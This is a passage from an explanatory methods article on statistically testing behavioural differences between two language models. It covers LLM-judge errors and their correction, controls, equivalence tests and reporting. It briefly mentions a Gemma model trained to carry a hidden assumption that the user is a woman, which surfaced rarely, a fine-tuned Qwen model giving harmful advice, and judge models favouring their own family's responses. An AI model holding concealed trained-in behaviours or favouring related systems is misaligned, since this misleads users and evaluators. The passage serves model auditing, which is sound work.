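Sun and colleagues altered the responses to find out which information the classifier needed. With four smaller models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when they instructed the models to keep responses short, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text. Shuffling the words in each response had little effect, which suggests that much of the information lies in the choice of words. But accuracy also stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the responses, and it was still well above chance on summaries.

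These results are hard to turn into a ranking of causes. If one model uses both more headings and longer words than another, removing the headings may barely reduce accuracy even if headings are important, because word length is enough to tell the models apart. The experiments do show that no single surface feature accounts for most of the classifier's success.

Sun and colleagues also used language models to describe the differences. According to these descriptions, ChatGPT tends to give detailed explanations, while Claude is more concise and direct. The classifier's 99.3% accuracy on this pair does not show that this description is correct, since the classifier may rely on other differences.

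### Measuring how much the readable findings explain

An analyst can use both kinds of test on the same responses to estimate how much a list of readable findings leaves out. On the exploration set, she trains an opaque classifier and also finds and freezes a list of readable hypotheses. She then fits a simple second classifier that uses only the judge's scores on those hypotheses. Let a_C be the opaque classifier's accuracy on the held-out set, and a_R the readable one's. The share of the separation that the findings account for is

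(a_R − ½) / (a_C − ½).

Suppose an opaque classifier could tell the two Gemini versions apart 75% of the time (an invented figure). The finding about tables, which is 56.6% accurate, would account for 6.6 of the classifier's 25 percentage points above chance, or about 26%. The analyst would know that the finding was real and that much of the difference remained undescribed.

The shares of separate findings can't simply be summed, because findings often overlap. If the responses with tables are also the ones with headings, adding a finding about headings may not raise the total at all. The calculation can also overstate how complete the list is, because the opaque classifier's accuracy may fall short of the limit of 1/2 + TV/2. In that case, even a share of 100% would leave differences that neither classifier had found.

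A further test can check whether the readable features explain the whole difference between the models. To keep the held-out responses independent, the analyst takes one response per prompt, choosing the model at random. She groups these responses by their readable features, such as whether they contain a table, and shuffles the model labels within each group. If the opaque classifier's scores separate the models better with the true labels than with nearly all of the shuffled ones, tables cannot be the whole difference. This conclusion requires an accurate judge, because any tables the judge missed could also help the classifier separate the models within the group marked as having none.

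Responses that the opaque classifier labels correctly and confidently, but the readable one gets wrong, are a good place to search for further differences. VibeCheck uses misclassified pairs in a similar way. Any hypothesis these responses suggest needs to be tested on fresh held-out data.

The share of a classifier's separation that a finding explains does not measure the finding's importance. Suppose one model gives dangerous advice in 3.4% of its responses and the other never does. A rule that spots this advice perfectly would identify the model with only 51.7% accuracy. If a classifier reaches 95% accuracy from greetings and punctuation, the rule would account for less than 4% of the classifier's separation above chance, yet the dangerous advice could be the only difference that should stop a release.

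## What can a validated difference fail to show?

When a frozen hypothesis passes its held-out test, the judge's scores differ between the two models on the prompt bank. An analyst needs further evidence to conclude that the models differ in the way the hypothesis describes, or that a particular training change caused the difference.

### Judge errors that shrink a difference

Suppose the judge decides whether each response has a trait. Its sensitivity s is the probability that it answers yes when the trait is present, and its specificity t is the probability that it answers no when the trait is absent. If a model's true rate is r, the judge reports the rate

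p = s r + (1 − t)(1 − r) = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1) r.

If s and t are the same for both models, the term 1 − t cancels when we subtract one rate from the other:

observed gap = (s + t − 1) × true gap.

If a judge has sensitivity s = 0.8 and specificity t = 0.9, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 7. The true gap is multiplied by s + t − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

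Errors of this kind lower the test's power, especially when the trait is rare, but they don't create false findings. In the earlier example of dangerous advice, where the true rates were 3.4% and zero, this judge would flag 12.4% and 10% of responses, most of them wrongly. The test would then need about 4,300 responses in total instead of 355.

### Judge errors that create a difference

The cancellation fails if the judge makes different errors on the two models. Suppose both models hedge in 20% of their responses, and the judge detects 90% of these. One model writes longer answers, which produce more false positives, so the judge's specificity is 85% for that model and 95% for the other. The measured rates are then 30% and 22%. With 1,000 responses from each model, the p-value for this difference is about 0.00005, even though the true rates are equal.

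The test correctly detects a difference between the models' responses, but they differ in length rather than hedging. More data would only make the false claim about hedging look more certain. Running the procedure on two identical models wouldn't expose the problem either, because the judge's error rates would be the same for both.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured such errors on questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as correct or incorrect. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

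| Subject | True gap | According to Mistral Large | According to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |

The 95% intervals for all four judged gaps excluded zero, so anyone relying on either judge would have confidently picked the wrong winner in biology. Both judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen (J of 0.38 and 0.53) than for Gemma 3 (0.09 and 0.18). The study concerns correctness, but the same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no judgment.

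Some biases depend on which model is the judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families choose between responses from those families, with no model judging its own. Each family's judge favoured that family's responses more than the other three judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, which suggests but doesn't establish that predictability causes the bias. An analyst comparing a Qwen model with a Llama model should therefore use a judge from neither family. Swapping the order of the two responses also changed 55.4% of verdicts. Scoring one response at a time, as Pope and colleagues do, avoids this order effect.

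Length is another common source of error. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language models' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with response length, while human ratings correlated at only 0.44. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong verbosity bias in cheap models but none in frontier ones. This bias could affect the methods described earlier, which often use a cheap judge to afford hundreds of judgments per hypothesis.

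A second judge helps only if its errors differ from the first judge's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models whose errors were highly correlated, even between models from different providers. More comparisons by the same judge don't help. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that comparisons alone cannot separate the quality of a response from the judge's preference for features such as length. The simplest check for a trait that a program can count, such as tables, is to count it, while other traits require human labels.

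### Correcting the scores with human labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve the first formula above for the true rate:

estimated r = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. People estimate s and t by labelling a sample of responses and comparing their labels with the judge's. In one of the paper's examples, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it reports a rate of 30%. About 200 human labels give a 95% interval 10 percentage points wide if the judge has scored a very large number of responses.

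Estimating s and t once and using them for both models can save money, but it assumes that their values are the same for both. When Fiedler did this for the biology questions, the estimated gaps moved from −12.7 and −11.5 points to −33.0 and −21.8, even further from the truth. He recommends first checking whether J differs between the models, as it clearly did in biology. In mathematics, however, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the shared correction still produced a false gap, so passing this check is not enough.

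A safer method corrects each model with its own labels. Prediction-powered inference, as described in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), subtracts the judge's average error:

estimated r = p − average of (judge's label − human label),

where a label is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the hedging example, suppose people label 200 further responses from each model. The judge's rate is typically about 10 points too high for the model with longer answers and 2 points too high for the other, so both corrected rates are about 20% and the gap disappears. Its margin of error is about 7 points, though, and the human labels alone would have given about 8. Here the judge's 2,000 scores add very little.

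A refinement called PPI++ gives a less informative judge less weight. In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, its estimates of the gap were −0.9 and −0.8 points, with intervals that included the true value. In biology, its estimates of 14.9 and 13.7 points were in the right direction but too large.

Correcting for a poor judge's errors may give a less precise estimate than using human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the results of Lee and colleagues imply that both must be at least 85% before the Rogan–Gladen estimate can be more precise than the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the corresponding condition. Human labels are also imperfect, and the two researchers whose labels Awuni and colleagues used agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

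### The right answer for the wrong reason

If a hypothesis calls model 1 careful and analytical, the judge might attribute the longer or more fluent responses to model 1, whether or not they are analytical. The AUC could then be high even if the description were wrong. Pope and colleagues therefore treat a validated hypothesis as evidence of a difference, though some of its clauses may be inaccurate.

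Four controls can help find out what the judge is using. The analyst should choose them before opening the held-out set.

The simplest check on the judge is to give it an irrelevant hypothesis about a trait that people have found equally common in both models, such as "model 1 mentions the weather more often". The AUC should be close to 0.5. Several irrelevant hypotheses give a baseline, and some of them should describe good qualities, because a judge may attribute every good quality to well-written responses.

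The analyst can also swap the models in the real hypothesis, so that "model 1 is more analytical" becomes "model 2 is more analytical". If the wording determines the scores, an AUC of 0.70 should become about 0.30. If it falls only to 0.55, the judge is partly favouring one model's responses regardless of the wording. The swap can't detect every false cue. For example, if the judge mistakes long responses for analytical ones, its scores will still reverse.

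Testing each clause of a bundled hypothesis separately shows which clauses have support. In this invented example, the judge scores 200 responses from each model four times.

| Hypothesis about model 1 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Uses tables, cites sources and adds warnings | 0.72 |
| Uses tables | 0.71 |
| Adds warnings | 0.56 |
| Cites sources | 0.50 |

The clause about tables accounts for nearly all of the result. The p-value for the clause about warnings is about 0.019, just above the Bonferroni cut-off for three clauses, and there is no evidence for the clause about sources. Shortening a hypothesis does not always lower its AUC. When Pope and colleagues shortened one about human monitoring of AI, its AUC rose from 0.730 to 0.789.

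Even a single-clause hypothesis can pass for the wrong reason, so the most direct control is to remove the trait from the text. For a hypothesis about tables, a language model rewrites every held-out response, turning tables into prose and changing as little else as possible. Responses without tables are rewritten too, because otherwise traces of the rewriting could reveal which model used more tables. The judge then scores the new versions against the same hypothesis. If the AUC falls from 0.71 to about 0.5, the judge was probably responding to the tables, but if it only falls to 0.65, the judge was mostly using something else. A person should check a sample of the rewritten responses, since removing a table may also make a response shorter or vaguer.

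### Other prompts and other settings

A difference is validated only for the prompt bank and decoding settings used in the test. Pope and colleagues sampled short, single-turn responses at a temperature of 1, so they could not have detected a habit that appears only at the end of a long answer or develops over several turns.

To find out how far a difference extends, the analyst can test the same hypothesis, unchanged, on a second prompt bank or at another temperature. Passing on one bank and failing on another does not show that the effect depends on the bank. If the gap is 6 points on the first and 3 on the second, each give or take 4, then the difference between the gaps is 3 points, give or take about 5.7, so the two gaps could easily be equal.

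Finding nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. The Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman almost never showed this on ordinary prompts. If a behaviour appears in a share q of responses, the probability of seeing it at least once in n independent responses is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A behaviour that appears on average once in 1,000 responses has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 3,000. If an analyst sees no cases in n responses, the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate is about 3/n, so a rate of 1.5% is still plausible after 200 responses without a case.

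The responses must be independent. Suppose the behaviour appears only on one kind of prompt, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of users' prompts. Sampling 30 responses to each of 100 random prompts also gives 3,000 responses, but the 100 prompts have only about a 10% chance of including one of that kind. A judge with a specificity of 99% would wrongly flag about 30 of 3,000 responses, compared with three real cases, so a person would have to read everything it flagged.

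Comparing two rare rates is harder still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a test needs about 23,500 responses from each model. Writing prompts that make the behaviour more likely is usually more efficient.

### Showing that a difference is small

An ordinary test can't support the claim that two models behave alike, because a high p-value may only mean there was too little data. An equivalence test can support it for one trait at a time. The analyst chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable gap between the models on that trait. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least that large, so rejecting it is evidence that the gap is smaller than the margin.

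Suppose the margin for a change in refusals is 5 percentage points, and both releases answer the same prompts in each of two hypothetical studies.

| | 80 prompts | 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new release refuses | 4 | 14 |
| Only the old release refuses | 2 | 10 |
| Observed gap | 2.5 points | 1.0 point |
| p-value, McNemar's exact test | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 90% interval for the gap | −2.5 to 7.5 | −1.0 to 3.0 |

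Neither p-value is significant, but the second interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. The larger study therefore shows equivalence within the margin, while the smaller one does not rule out a rise of 7 points. Checking the 90% interval this way is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a gap of 5 points or more and one against a gap of −5 points or less.

If only an increase matters, the analyst can report the upper end of the interval, which is a one-sided 95% bound. In the larger study, the bound on the rise in the refusal rate is 3 points, assuming a perfect judge. If J is 0.7 for both releases, the bound on the true rise is 3/0.7, or about 4.3 points. If J is 0.5, the bound is 6 points, which is outside the margin.

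The margin must reflect what matters in the application, like the threshold that Ciaperoni and colleagues use to define a behavioural shift. If the analyst sets it after seeing the interval, she can declare almost any two models equivalent.

### Importance, cause and competing descriptions

A statistically significant difference may have little effect on users. If refusals rise by 20 percentage points on medical questions in Spanish, and those questions make up 0.5% of a service's traffic, the change affects about 1 conversation in 1,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people who are refused, which a p-value does not measure.

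A difference between two releases does not show what caused it. The developer may have changed the training data, the reward model and the default instructions at the same time. The cause is easier to identify if the models differ by one known modification, but that modification may itself have several parts. Pope and colleagues suggest that their distilled Llama model rejected harmful statements more consistently because of the human feedback used to train the DeepSeek model. To test that explanation, researchers could repeat the training with reasoning from a version of DeepSeek that had received no such feedback.

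Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend placebo controls for separating the effect of a specific change from the general effects of further training. For a model trained on medical advice, the placebo could be the same amount of training on neutral text. They also suggest examining intermediate versions of the model to find when the behaviour first appeared, and testing a proposed cause by changing it and checking whether the behaviour changes.

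Chance also affects training, so two runs of the same recipe can produce models that behave differently. Thousands of responses from one pair of models can establish that those two models differ, but not that a change in the recipe caused the difference. In a test of the recipe change, each training run counts as one observation. With three runs that include the change and three that don't, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so even perfect separation between the two groups gives a one-sided p-value of 1/20 in a permutation test.

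Finally, several descriptions may fit the same difference. Kempf and colleagues compared two methods that produced different descriptions of the fine-tuned Qwen model's advice, one calling it harmful and the other simplified or overly confident. If most of the harmful answers are also overconfident, both descriptions will pass validation on the same responses. To choose between them, an analyst needs cases that fit only one description, such as confident advice that is harmless and cautious advice that is harmful. If the fine-tuned model gives more of the first kind and no more of the second, "overconfident" is the better description.

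### What to report

Fiedler's checklist for studies with language-model judges covers the corrections and intervals. To let others repeat a comparison of two models, a report should also describe the search and the prompts. It should state:

- the exact versions of both models, the dates of the requests, the default instructions and the decoding settings, including the length limit;
- the source of the prompt bank, how the analyst divided it, and the number of responses per prompt;
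- the proposer's version and instructions, and how many candidates went to the held-out test;
- every frozen hypothesis word for word, including those that failed, with its direction and scoring rule;
- the judge's version and instructions, with its sensitivity and specificity for each model and the number of human labels behind them;
- the statistical test, the unit of observation and the correction for multiple tests;
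- the size of each difference with an interval, and which sources of randomness the interval covers;
- the results of any controls, and for each negative result an upper bound or the smallest difference that the test could reliably detect.

Publishing the responses and the judge's scores as well would let others check the analysis after a provider withdraws one of the models.
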